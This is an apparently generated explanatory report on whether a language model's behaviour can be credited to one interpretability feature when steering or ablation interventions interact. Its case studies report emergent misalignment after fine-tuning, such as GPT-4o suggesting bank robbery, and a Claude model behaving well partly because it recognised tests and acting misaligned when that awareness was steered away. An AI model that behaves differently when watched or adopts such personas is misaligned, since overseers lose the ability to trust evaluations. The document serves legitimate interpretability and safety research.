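# Can a change in a language model's behaviour be credited to a single feature when interventions interact?

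## What it means to say that a feature drove a behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computation inside it. Researchers record the numbers a trained language model computes while it processes text, and look for patterns they can name, such as one that appears whenever the text is in Portuguese. They call such a pattern a feature. Then they strengthen or remove one feature and see whether the model's output changes. If it does, they often report that the feature caused, or drove, the behaviour.

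A model contains many thousands of features, and strengthening one might change the model's behaviour a lot when some other feature is already strong, but very little when it is not. An experiment that changes only one feature cannot detect this. So "the feature drove the behaviour" can mean several different things, some of which may be true of a given model while others are false.

### From activations to features

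A language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network then takes the list as input and adds its output to it. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare this running total, called the residual stream, to a shared memory in which different parts of the network store and retrieve information. After the last layer, the model converts the total into logits, which are scores for each possible next token. An activation, written $h$ below, is the list at one layer and one token.

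The separate entries of $h$ are hard to interpret. A model represents far more concepts than $h$ has entries, so the concepts overlap, and a single neuron ends up responding to several unrelated subjects. Researchers call this superposition. The usual way around it is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. As Tan, He and colleagues (2026) set out in *SAEScientist-Bench*, the encoder half of the SAE takes $h$ and returns a strength $z_f$ for every direction in the dictionary, almost all of them zero. The decoder half adds the directions back up:

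$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_f z_f d_f$$

Here $d_f$ is the direction for feature $f$, $b$ is a constant, and $\hat{h}$ is the SAE's approximation of $h$, which is always slightly off. The dictionary that Tan and colleagues use for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT has 131,072 directions.

In this report, a feature is a direction in a model's activations that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. Most features come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but some researchers compute a direction more simply, by subtracting the average activation on one class of texts from the average on another. A person or another language model then names the feature after reading the passages on which it is strongest. The name is based only on correlation, so researchers have to intervene on the feature to test whether it affects what the model does.

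### Steering, ablation and the outcome

To steer a feature is to change its strength while the model runs. The commonest method adds the feature's direction to the activation,

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha d_f,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size and sign of the push, and the model then carries on from the altered activation. Another method fixes $z_f$ at a chosen value. Any large push can disturb a model's output, so Tan and colleagues also steer along a random direction of the same length and count only the effect beyond that.

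Ablation removes a feature's contribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes this as setting the feature's strength to zero, $z_f \leftarrow 0$. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) subtract $z_f d_f$ from the activation $h$ and leave the rest unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) also describes replacing an activation with its average over a dataset, or with its value from a run on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda find the average slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. SAE features are an exception, since a feature that is absent from a text has strength zero.

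The outcome is the number that the experimenter compares with and without the intervention. It might be accuracy on a set of questions, or the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer, and the choice can decide the finding. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a small Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. They took the features that training had strengthened and steered them in the earlier model. Strict accuracy, which counts a correct answer only if it is in the required wrapper, rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the fully trained model's 17.5%. Lenient accuracy, which ignores the wrapper, changed only modestly. Steering these features mainly changed how the model presented its answers and had only a small effect on how often they were correct.

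*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a claim about a single feature. In a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the researchers picked out a feature that is active on words like "Oh!" that mark surprise or realisation in conversation. They gave the model 1,024 problems from the Countdown game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and added the feature's direction at every token with a strength of 10. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, while a strength of −10 lowered it to 23.8%. Steering other, randomly chosen features produced much smaller gains, which is good evidence that the effect is particular to this direction.

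But all of those runs changed one feature against the same background, meaning the state of all the other features. For Kim and colleagues, the background was whatever state the unsteered model was in. These runs don't show whether the surprise feature would add 27.7 points, or 5, or 40, if they had first ablated or strengthened a second feature.

### An example with two features

Suppose a model answers 40% of a set of questions correctly with no steering. Steering feature A alone raises accuracy to 50%, steering feature B alone raises it to 44%, and steering both raises it to 70%.

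The joint gain is 70 − 40 = 30 points. To measure how much of that came from A, we could switch A on in the unsteered model or switch it off in the model with both features on.

| | Switched on alone | Removed from the pair | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 50 − 40 = 10 | 70 − 44 = 26 | 18 |
| Feature B | 44 − 40 = 4 | 70 − 50 = 20 | 12 |
| Sum | 14 | 46 | 30 |

Two researchers can both run the experiment correctly and get different totals for the same 30-point change. One who only adds features will account for 14 points, while one who only removes them will account for 46, which is more than the whole change.

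The discrepancy comes from the interaction, which is the joint effect of two interventions minus the sum of their separate effects. Here it is 30 − 14, or written out in full,

$$70 - 50 - 44 + 40 = 16.$$

The same 16 points are the difference between A's effect with B on and A's effect with B off (26 − 10), and likewise for B (20 − 4). Adding the features one at a time leaves out the interaction. Removing them one at a time counts it twice, because taking away either feature removes all of it (14 + 16 + 16 = 46). The averages count it once. If the interaction were zero, the effects would be additive, all three columns would agree, and the choice of experiment would hardly matter.

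The decoder is linear, so two features' contributions add exactly inside $h$, but their effects on the outcome need not add. The outcome depends on everything the model computes after $h$, and Ma and colleagues point out that this later computation can make the effects reinforce or suppress each other.

Epidemiologists have used this arithmetic for decades. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014) applies the same formula to the risk of lung cancer, which in one dataset was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.95% for smokers, 0.67% for people exposed to asbestos, and 4.50% for those with both. The interaction is 2.99 percentage points, about two thirds of the risk in the doubly exposed group. The tutorial warns that the sign of an interaction can depend on the scale. Smoking and asbestos together multiply the risk by about 41, which is less than the product of their separate ratios, about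 52, so the interaction is negative when measured by ratios. In the 40/50/44/70 example it is positive on both scales (a ratio of 1.75, against 1.25 × 1.10 = 1.375), but other numbers could give different signs. Interaction here always means the difference in the outcome's own units.

The total of 46 out of 30 also has a medical counterpart. The attributable fraction of a disease is the proportion of cases that would disappear if a given exposure were removed. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, notes that these fractions usually add up to more than 100% when epidemiologists compute them for one exposure at a time, since a heart attack attributable to high blood pressure may also be attributable to high cholesterol. Likewise, removing feature A loses 87% of the gain and removing feature B loses 67%. Both percentages correctly describe the effect of removing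 one feature, but they are not shares of a single total.

### Four claims in one sentence

"A drove the gain" could mean that A is sufficient for the gain in this background, that A is necessary for it in this background, that A raises accuracy on average, or that a definite share of the gain belongs to A. Each claim requires different evidence.

To show that A is sufficient, a researcher compares the model with neither feature on to the model with only A on, and finds a difference of 10 points. Steering is normally a test of this kind. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) counts a set of features as sufficient if activating it improves reasoning in the target language, but cautions that this is not logical sufficiency. Because an improvement of any size meets this criterion, it is more informative to measure how much of the full effect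 the feature reproduces alone, which for A is 10 of the 30 points.

Steering a single feature sometimes produces most of the effect of steering a whole group. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how models recall facts about countries. Steering a whole group of related features changed the answer as intended in 96% of cases when the target was the country, 93% when it was the relation (which fact about the country), and 90% when it was both. Steering only the most influential feature for each target worked in 83%, 83% and 75% of cases. Someone who wants to control the model's answers could reasonably stop at one feature. However, the comparison doesn't include steering the rest of the group without that top feature, so it doesn't show whether the top feature is necessary.

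To test whether A is necessary, the researcher compares the other two runs. Accuracy is 70 with both features on and 44 with only B on, so turning A off lowers it by 26 points. The sufficiency test compared accuracies of 40 and 50, with B off in both runs. The two tests have no run in common, so the result of one does not constrain the result of the other. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about experiments that copy activations between prompts, where restoring a behaviour and breaking it are different tests and neither result implies the other.

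Besides the formatting features, Du and colleagues identified a small set of features tied to arithmetic reasoning. Ablating that set cut mathematical accuracy substantially, while ablating matched formatting features or random ones did almost nothing. Yet injecting the same set into the model from before reinforcement learning recovered only a small fraction of the gain from that training. The features therefore appear far more important when measured by ablation than by steering.

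Negative steering is a poor substitute for ablation when testing whether a model needs a feature. The surprise feature in the Countdown experiment is active on only 0.016% of tokens in ordinary text, so on most tokens, steering by −10 probably subtracts something that was not there. The resulting drop from 27.1% to 23.8% shows that the model is sensitive to the steering, but it is weak evidence that the model needs the feature.

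To claim that A raises accuracy on average, an experimenter needs all four runs. A's effects in the two backgrounds, 10 and 26 points, average 18, which statisticians call A's main effect. This is a fair summary if both backgrounds matter equally, which is the experimenter's decision rather than a property of the model. If B were on for nine questions out of ten in normal use, the relevant average would be 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 26 = 24.4. An average can also hide large effects, since a feature that adds 20 points in one background and subtracts 20 in the other has a main effect of zero. Each further feature doubles the number of backgrounds, so ten other features give 1,024. Factorial designs are used to organise such experiments.

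Further runs cannot establish how much of the gain belongs to A, because all four accuracies are already known. The 16 points that appear only when both features are on can be divided in several ways. Splitting them equally gives A 18 points and B 12. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a feature's added effect over every order of switching the features on, gives the same result. Splitting them in proportion to the solo effects gives A about 21.4 and B about 8.6. Giving them all to the feature switched on second gives A 10 and B 20 if B was second, or A 26 and B 4 if A was second. Each division adds up to 30 and fits the data.

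Levine cites the statistician Kempthorne, who argued in 1978 that attempts to divide causation numerically among factors that act together are meaningless. This objection applies fully to shares, but not to the effects of 10 and 26, because each of those describes what happens under a stated intervention. An alternative is to stop assigning everything to single causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* attributes disease to classes of causes that act together, with weights that sum to exactly 100%. A similar approach to the example assigns 10 points to A, 4 to B and 16 to the pair, which describes the four runs accurately without giving A a share of the 16.

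### When either feature is enough

In another case, accuracy is again 40 with no steering, but it is 60 with A, 60 with B, and 60 with both. Either feature alone is enough to produce the 20-point gain, and neither is necessary for it, because removing one from the pair leaves accuracy at 60. The solo effects sum to 40, the losses from removal sum to 0, and the joint gain is 20. The interaction is 60 − 60 − 60 + 40 = −20.

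Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If either child had held back, the bottle would still have broken, so removing one rock at a time would reveal no cause. A researcher who ablates a model's features one at a time would likewise miss both A and B, and could conclude that the model gets to 60 by a route that involves neither. Mueller recommends testing in both directions, by ablating a feature where it is active and injecting it where it is not.

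Perfect redundancy may be rare. Mueller notes that as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model for components that act simultaneously, and that when several components promote the same output, each usually adds a measurable amount of its own. A milder version of the example, in which both features together give 65, is probably closer to real cases. Removing A then lowers the result by 5 points. That drop is detectable, but it is only a quarter of the 20 points that A adds alone, and an experimenter with a cut-off of 10 points would still discard A.

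In real models, installing a feature's value can have a larger effect than removing it, or a smaller one. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, computed a direction in each of two models that separates questions about things the model knows from questions about things it does not. They then copied the direction's values between matched questions and measured how often the model declined to answer. In Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, installing the "unknown" value reproduced 0.89 of the natural difference between the two kinds of question, while removing it eliminated only 0.07. This is close to the redundant case (1 and 0). In Gemma 2 2B-IT, installing the value reproduced 0.27 and removing it eliminated 0.61, which is much closer to feature A in the first example (0.33 and 0.87).

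The resemblance is suggestive, but Che and Li changed one direction at a time, so their results do not show what the direction interacts with, or whether it interacts with anything researchers would recognise as a feature. They suggest that later parts of the Llama model may compensate for the removal, in which case 0.07 underestimates the direction's contribution. Checking this would require finding the compensating part and removing it together with the direction.

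## How researchers test features one at a time

Researchers usually change one direction at a time, as Che and Li did. They rank the features in a dictionary to get a shortlist, steer or ablate each shortlisted feature on its own, compare the effects with those of random features, and credit the behaviour to the feature with the largest effect.

### Ranking the candidates

Researchers need a shortlist of features because steering takes a lot of computation. To measure one feature's effect, they have to generate many answers with that feature steered and have a second language model grade them. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) say this is why their team at OpenAI steers only a small part of a dictionary of about two million features.

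The simplest way to rank features after training has changed a model's behaviour is to compare each feature's average activation before and after training and put the largest increases first. But a feature can become more active without causing the behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used a similar ranking in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, which studied four open-weight models. They trained one copy of each model on harmful answers and another on harmless answers from the same field, then ranked features by how much more active they were in the first copy. They found no correlation between a feature's rank and the effect of steering it.

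Dupre la Tour and Mossing prefer to rank by attribution, which estimates what ablating each feature would do without actually running the ablation. They take an answer that shows the behaviour and compute the model's loss $L$ on it, which is low if the model finds the answer likely. The estimated change in loss from setting feature $f$ to its average level is

$$\Delta L_f \approx -(g \cdot d_f)\,\big((h-\bar{h}) \cdot d_f\big),$$

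where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation $h$, and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation over many prompts. One backward pass through the model gives $g$, and after that each feature costs only two dot products. In both of their case studies, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by activation change.

The formula assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate as the feature's strength changes. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that the formula works badly on a plateau, where the loss curve is flat. Redundant features can create a plateau. If either of two features is enough for the behaviour, a small change to one makes almost no difference while the other is on, so attribution may leave both off the shortlist.

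### Choosing what to put in a feature's place

To ablate a feature or any other component, a researcher has to decide what "off" means. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the common methods with their own, optimal ablation.

| Ablation | Replacement value | What the rest of the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | A value the component may never take in normal use |
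| Mean | Its average over a dataset | The same typical value on every prompt |
| Resampled | Its value on a random other prompt | A normal value that may contradict the current prompt |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched prompt with the key detail changed | A normal value that mostly fits the current prompt |
| Optimal | The constant that raises the loss least | The least disruptive constant |

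With all five methods, components earlier in the network keep their values for the current prompt, while later ones change in response to the replacement. The background is therefore the ordinary model on that prompt, and the methods differ in how poorly the replacement fits it. The choice of method matters even more when researchers ablate everything except a small group of components, because the replacements then make up most of the background.

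Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can do damage. It can delete information that the model needed, or it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or leave it with a combination of internal values that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion reflects what the ablated component contributed.

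Optimal ablation minimises spoofing. Let $\ell(a)$ be the average loss when the replacement is the constant $a$. Optimal ablation uses the constant that minimises $\ell(a)$. Any other method that ignores the current prompt has a loss equal to $\ell(a)$ for some constant, or to an average of $\ell(a)$ over several constants, so its loss can't be lower.

The measured importance of a component can depend heavily on the ablation method. Li and Janson ablated attention heads and other components of GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences where it has to predict which of two people receives an object. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling, and 33% as much as mean ablation. The gap may well be smaller for SAE features, because zero is a normal value for them.

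### Comparing with random features

A random control tests whether any push of the same size would have had the same effect. Vetter and colleagues steered 50 random features in each model, drawn from the same 200 top-ranked features as the ones they had selected by meaning. They recorded the highest rate of misaligned answers that each feature could produce without making the model incoherent. In the Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen models, this rate averaged between 0.06% and 0.20% for random features and between 2.2% and 4.6% for selected ones. The averages for selected features are also low because only about a fifth of those features worked at all.

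*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses stricter controls. It compares real steering directions with three kinds of substitute: directions of the same length, directions computed after shuffling the labels on the examples, and directions that disrupt the model equally on unrelated prompts. The real directions increased the intended behaviour by an average of 0.124, while the gains from all three substitutes were near zero.

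Passing a random control doesn't prove that an effect is specific to one feature. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports an experiment with directions that each represent a task. In a Qwen model, the direction for the correct task had an effect of 0.544, which was higher than a random direction's 0.175 but lower than the 0.612 to 0.665 of three comparison directions that also had meaningful structure. In a Llama model, the same test clearly separated the correct direction, at 0.824, from the others, which scored no more than 0.085. Steering along a random direction can also change a model's behaviour. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that some models drifted noticeably towards English when steered this way.

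None of these controls can detect an interaction, because the researchers steer each random feature alone too.

### The toxic persona feature

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. A model fine-tuned to do one narrow thing badly, such as writing insecure code, may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. After OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

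In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the features responsible for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on bad advice in several fields and on insecure code, then used another copy of GPT-4o to grade the answers to 44 test prompts. Their SAE had 2.1 million features, which OpenAI calls latents. They took the 1,000 whose activation had risen most after fine-tuning and steered the original model with each one at a strength of 0.4, where 1 is the typical size of an activation at that layer. They kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment and tried each at 15 strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75. A feature's final score was the misalignment it caused at the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The final set had ten features.

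The strongest feature was number 10 in the ranking, which they named the "toxic persona" feature. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and on prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by giving it a character to play. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less so. According to OpenAI's summary, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), subtracting it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. The size of the effect therefore depended on which fine-tuned model they subtracted it from.

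Wang and colleagues chose a different strength for each feature, so the "strongest" feature here is the one that could push the model furthest before its answers became incoherent. That can be much further than fine-tuning pushes it. When Vetter and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 27B, a single feature produced 62% misaligned answers, while fine-tuning had produced at most 35%. The 62% measures what steering can do, and it would make no sense to conclude from it that the feature accounts for 177% of the effect of fine-tuning.

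Wang and colleagues steered the ten features separately and report no joint steering in the main text or the appendix on sparse autoencoders. They acknowledge that they have a limited understanding of how the features relate to behaviour, and suggest that working out how the features interact may require studying the model's circuits.

Their other results give some reason to expect interactions. Fine-tuning raised several of the ten features at once, in combinations that depended on the data. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate two sarcasm features, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. The features also caused different kinds of bad behaviour. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm features did. No fine-tuned model had the same pattern of misbehaviour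 as any one steered feature. The sum of the single-feature effects might reproduce those patterns, but this can't be checked without runs that steer several features at once.

The shortlist can also affect which feature ranks strongest. In a later experiment with a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, Dupre la Tour and Mossing found that the strongest feature was one they call "provocative", which is active on angry political argument. It increased misalignment by 53% and was also the strongest feature for a second fault, in which a model endorses a user's beliefs when it shouldn't.

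### The assistant persona feature

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported the reverse experiment. The researchers took the 1,000 features that fine-tuning had weakened most, rather than those it had strengthened, and added each one back to the misaligned models separately, at a fixed strength of 0.4.

The feature that had weakened most was also the best at restoring good behaviour. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature, and it is especially active on the marker that opens each assistant message. Adding it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. All the other features that reduced misalignment made the models less coherent.

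In the model fine-tuned on insecure code, subtracting the toxic persona feature removes nearly all the misalignment, and so does adding the assistant persona feature. If each feature got full credit for the misalignment its intervention removes, the credit would add up to nearly 200%.

Vetter and colleagues report exact figures for a similar case. Their Gemma 2 model, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, gave misaligned answers 27.5% of the time. Subtracting a feature for megalomaniacal declarations lowered the rate to about 1%, and adding a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty lowered it to 1.25%. The two effects are each about 26 points and add up to more than 52, but the rate could fall by at most 27.5 points. The interventions must therefore interact, with a joint effect at least 25 points or so below the sum, although nobody tested them together. A joint test could show whether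 one feature still matters once the other has been changed.

OpenAI did not report a joint run for its two persona features either. Its post describes the misaligned personas as active drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protective, because adding many of the assistant features repairs a misaligned model, but subtracting them from the original model does little to make it misaligned. A protective feature should matter mainly when there is something to protect against, so this description implies that the two kinds of feature interact. Comparing the original and fine-tuned models does not isolate that interaction, because fine-tuning changed many things besides the toxic persona feature. Subtracting the assistant feature from the original model with the toxic persona feature on, and again with it off, would test for it directly.

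### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

AI companies have also used one-at-a-time tests to assess models before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigated whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. In 100 artificial scenarios that gave it a chance to act unethically, such as by deleting evidence, the model took no misaligned actions, but in over 80% of cases it wrote that the scenario looked like a test.

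The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent this awareness. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". They computed the other four by subtracting activations on contrasting prompts, for example those on a prompt that describes a scenario as real from those on one that describes it as fictional. They then steered against each direction at every token.

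All 14 interventions made the model mention testing less often. Some also produced misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, though for most interventions the rate was either zero or between 1% and 5%. Ten random SAE features, steered at the same strength as the chosen ones, reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that the chosen SAE features' effects weren't just damage from strong steering. The evidence is weaker for the other four directions, because Anthropic did not scale them to the same length.

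The effect of steering depended heavily on the setting. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised the number of cases with misaligned actions from zero to one or a few, and in a test about financial crime it did not change how often the model misbehaved. Steering had a much stronger effect on an earlier snapshot of the same model.

Anthropic steered against the 14 directions separately and reports no run that combined them. The researchers did add up the activations of four features, but only to see whether the total could predict behaviour. The lack of a combined run is important because several of the labels overlap, including "Fictional content and entities", "Fantasy / fiction" and "Fictional / hypothetical". If the model can recognise a test through any of these features, suppressing one leaves the others in place, and the 8–9% misalignment rate underestimates how often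 the model would misbehave with no awareness of being tested. If the features are all versions of one signal, and suppressing any of them removes it, then suppressing them together would have no further effect. Anthropic notes that misalignment stayed below the roughly 11% of the older Claude Sonnet 4, but that comparison holds only for steering against one direction at a time.

### A replication with mixed results

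In January 2026, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce the steering results that Anthropic had published for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. They used Llama 3.1 8B, with a public SAE for each of its 32 layers. They reproduced the basic result. The unsteered model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but when they turned up a coffee feature, it completed the sentence with coffee.

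The details were less reliable. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little influence. Changing the strength also had odd effects. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis only at strength 2. A feature about coffee and health produced coffee at strength 5 but tea at 6. With a feature labelled "pigeons and airborne topics", the model named the American robin, not a pigeon, when asked for an example of a bird at each of the three strengths tested.

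The results also depended on context. A feature labelled "references to coffee" turned out to respond to the letters "coff", so subtracting it from a sentence about a funeral replaced "coffin" with "casket". Testing only on prompts about drinks would not have revealed this.

These are single short continuations that Ronge and colleagues picked as illustrations, so they show that such failures exist but don't show how common they are. OpenAI's experiments are less exposed to such accidents because the researchers graded answers to many prompts and, in the toxic persona study, also adjusted the strength for each feature. Still, if features interact, one would expect sensitivity to context, since the prompt determines which other features are active. The replication did not vary a second feature, so it can't confirm that explanation.

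Ronge and colleagues also found five features with coffee-related labels in one layer, and could not tell them apart by testing words chosen to fit each label. Ablating only one of them could therefore understate how much the model relies on the concept of coffee.

### Why researchers work this way, and what they miss

The best argument for testing one feature at a time is that it replaces a correlation with an experiment. Before steering, Wang and colleagues knew only that the toxic persona feature had become more active. Steering showed that adding it was enough to make GPT-4o misaligned, and this remains true whatever the other features do in other backgrounds. Such findings can also be repeated. Three of the four Llama features that induced misalignment for Vetter and colleagues had appeared in earlier work by Arditi and Chen, who selected their features differently. For an engineer who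 only wants to repair a misaligned model, an intervention that gets misalignment below 1% is a success, even if another would have worked equally well.

The number of tests required is a good reason to test features one at a time at the start of a search, but a weaker one at the end. A shortlist of 1,000 features contains 499,500 pairs, which is far too many to steer and grade, but the final ten contain only 45. Wang and colleagues had already run 1,000 settings in the first round and 600 in the second, so testing every pair once would have added less than 3%. Even testing all 1,024 on-off combinations of the ten would have taken fewer settings than they had already run. The main difficulty is keeping the model's answers coherent. They had pushed each feature close to the point where the answers break down, and two such pushes at once would probably go past it, so a joint experiment would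 need lower strengths.

Without joint runs, researchers know each feature's effect under only one setting of the other features. Screening can also discard features that matter. Feature B in the first example adds little until A is on, so a feature like it might be dropped after the first round of steering.

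## Why the effects of two interventions fail to add up

In the first example, feature B adds 4 points without A and 20 points with it. This can happen because both interventions change the same activation, and everything the model computes afterwards depends on their combination. The experimenter's scoring method and the strength of the steering can also create or hide an interaction.

### Interaction as curvature

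Suppose a researcher plans to add two vectors to an activation $h$: $u$ for feature A and $v$ for feature B. Each is a feature's direction multiplied by its steering strength. Let $s$ and $r$, both between 0 and 1, be the fraction of each push that the researcher actually applies. The outcome is

$$Y(s,r) = F(h + su + rv),$$

where $F$ covers everything the model computes after $h$, plus the scoring of its output. The four runs of a two-feature experiment are the corners of a square, and the interaction is

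$$I = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0).$$

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, derive where this number comes from. The effect of B with A on is the sum of many small effects as $r$ rises from 0 to 1:

$$Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial Y}{\partial r}(1,r)\,dr.$$

The effect of B with A off is the same integral with $s = 0$. Subtracting it gives the interaction, which therefore depends on how much the slope $\partial Y/\partial r$ changes as $s$ goes from 0 to 1. Writing that change as an integral over $s$ gives

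$$I = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 Y}{\partial s\,\partial r}(s,r)\,ds\,dr.$$

The quantity inside the integral is the mixed second derivative, the rate at which B's effect changes as A gets stronger. The square has an area of 1, so $I$ is the average of this rate over all combinations of strengths. Positive and negative regions can cancel, so the interaction can be zero at full strength but large at half strength.

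By the chain rule, the mixed derivative equals $u^\top H v$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$ at the current activation. If $F$ is affine over the tested region (a constant plus a weighted sum of the activation's entries), $H$ is zero there and the effects add exactly, however strong the pushes are. Effects can also add when $F$ is not affine. For example, if $Y$ equals $f(s) + g(r)$, there is no interaction even when $f$ and $g$ are both strongly curved. A's effect might level off as A gets stronger without changing B's effect.

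Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a bound on the size of the interaction, which in this notation is

$$|I| \le \|u\|\,\|v\|\,\max\|H\|,$$

with the maximum taken over the tested region. For weak pushes, $H$ hardly changes across the square, so $I$ is close to $u^\top H v$ at the unsteered activation. Doubling both pushes then roughly doubles each solo effect but quadruples the interaction. A researcher who steers weakly could find that two features are nearly additive, while another who steers hard finds a large interaction between the same two. With very strong pushes this pattern can break down, because the curvature may be different further out.

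Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured interactions between one component of a model and everything that bypasses it. In GPT-2 small, they gradually moved each of six attention heads from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as expected when only one of the two changes gets larger. They then examined 129 small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, which store each variable in its own part of the activation. In 99 of them, the interaction was essentially zero for every component and every pair of prompts. A transformer can therefore be additive, but trained models don't separate their variables as cleanly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that compiled models probably don't reflect the interactions in real ones.

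Interactions can also arise when every step in the model is linear, if one intervention overwrites the result of the other. Suppose feature A in an early layer sets the strength of feature B in a later one, and the outcome is B's strength, which starts at 1. Ablating A, B or both brings the outcome to 0, so the interaction is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. Steering by adding 1 to A, to B or to both instead gives outcomes of 2, 2 and 3, so the interaction is 3 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 0. The results differ because fixing a feature's value discards whatever reached it from earlier layers, whereas adding a direction leaves that in place.

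### The curved parts of a transformer

The nonlinear steps in a transformer are normalisation, attention and the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately between attention layers. Khemais (2026) works out derivatives for all three in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*.

Normalisation rescales the activation to a standard size before each block uses it. Suppose $h$ has length 10 and steering A adds a push of length 10 at right angles to it. The total length rises to 14.1, so after normalisation the next block receives everything else in the activation about 29% weaker, including a small push from B, even if A and B are unrelated. In this example $h$ and the two pushes are all at right angles to each other, so the mixed derivative is zero at the unsteered activation and becomes nonzero only as A grows. Measuring it only at the unsteered activation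 would miss the interaction.

An attention head computes a score for every earlier token, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and copies a weighted mixture of information from those tokens. If intervention A raises the weight on one token from 0.1 to 0.8, and intervention B changes the information at that token by one unit, B contributes 0.1 units to the head's output without A and 0.8 with it. Two interventions can also weaken each other if each raises the weight on a different token, because the weights must sum to 1.

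Many recent models, including Qwen2.5, use gated MLPs, which multiply two signals. One signal, the gate, controls how much of the other gets through. If both start at 1, and intervention A doubles the gate while intervention B triples the other signal, the product rises from 1 to 2 with A alone, 3 with B alone and 6 with both. The interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2.

These derivatives explain why interactions occur but do not give useful estimates of their size. Khemais derived an upper limit on the curvature of normalisation followed by a gated MLP and checked it on five small transformers. The limit held in all 1,200 samples, but it was between 650 and 2,400 times larger than the largest curvature found. Khemais also looked for a rule to predict the sign of an interaction between interventions in different layers and found none. The sign depends on how much of the first change reaches the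 later layer and how sensitive the second component is to that particular change, and neither can be worked out from the effects of the two interventions measured separately.

Overlap between feature directions also contributes, since superposition means that they cannot all be at right angles. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered three features of Qwen3-1.7B together. The cosines between pairs of directions were −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. With this modest overlap, the sum of the three unit vectors had length 1.91, 10% longer than the 1.73 it would have been if the directions were at right angles.

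If two directions are identical, adding B just doubles the dose of A. With $u = v$, the interaction becomes

$$I = F(h+2u) - 2F(h+u) + F(h),$$

which is the difference between the effect of a double dose and twice the effect of a single one. Ablating identical directions is redundant, since the second ablation has nothing left to remove. Directions at right angles avoid this double counting, but they can still interact, for example when one controls a gate and the other controls the signal passing through it.

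### When the scale creates the interaction

$F$ includes the scoring of the output, so some of the curvature may come from the scoring alone. For a question with two possible answers, the difference between their logits is the log-odds of the first answer, written $\ell$ below. The model's final step converts it into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell}}.$$

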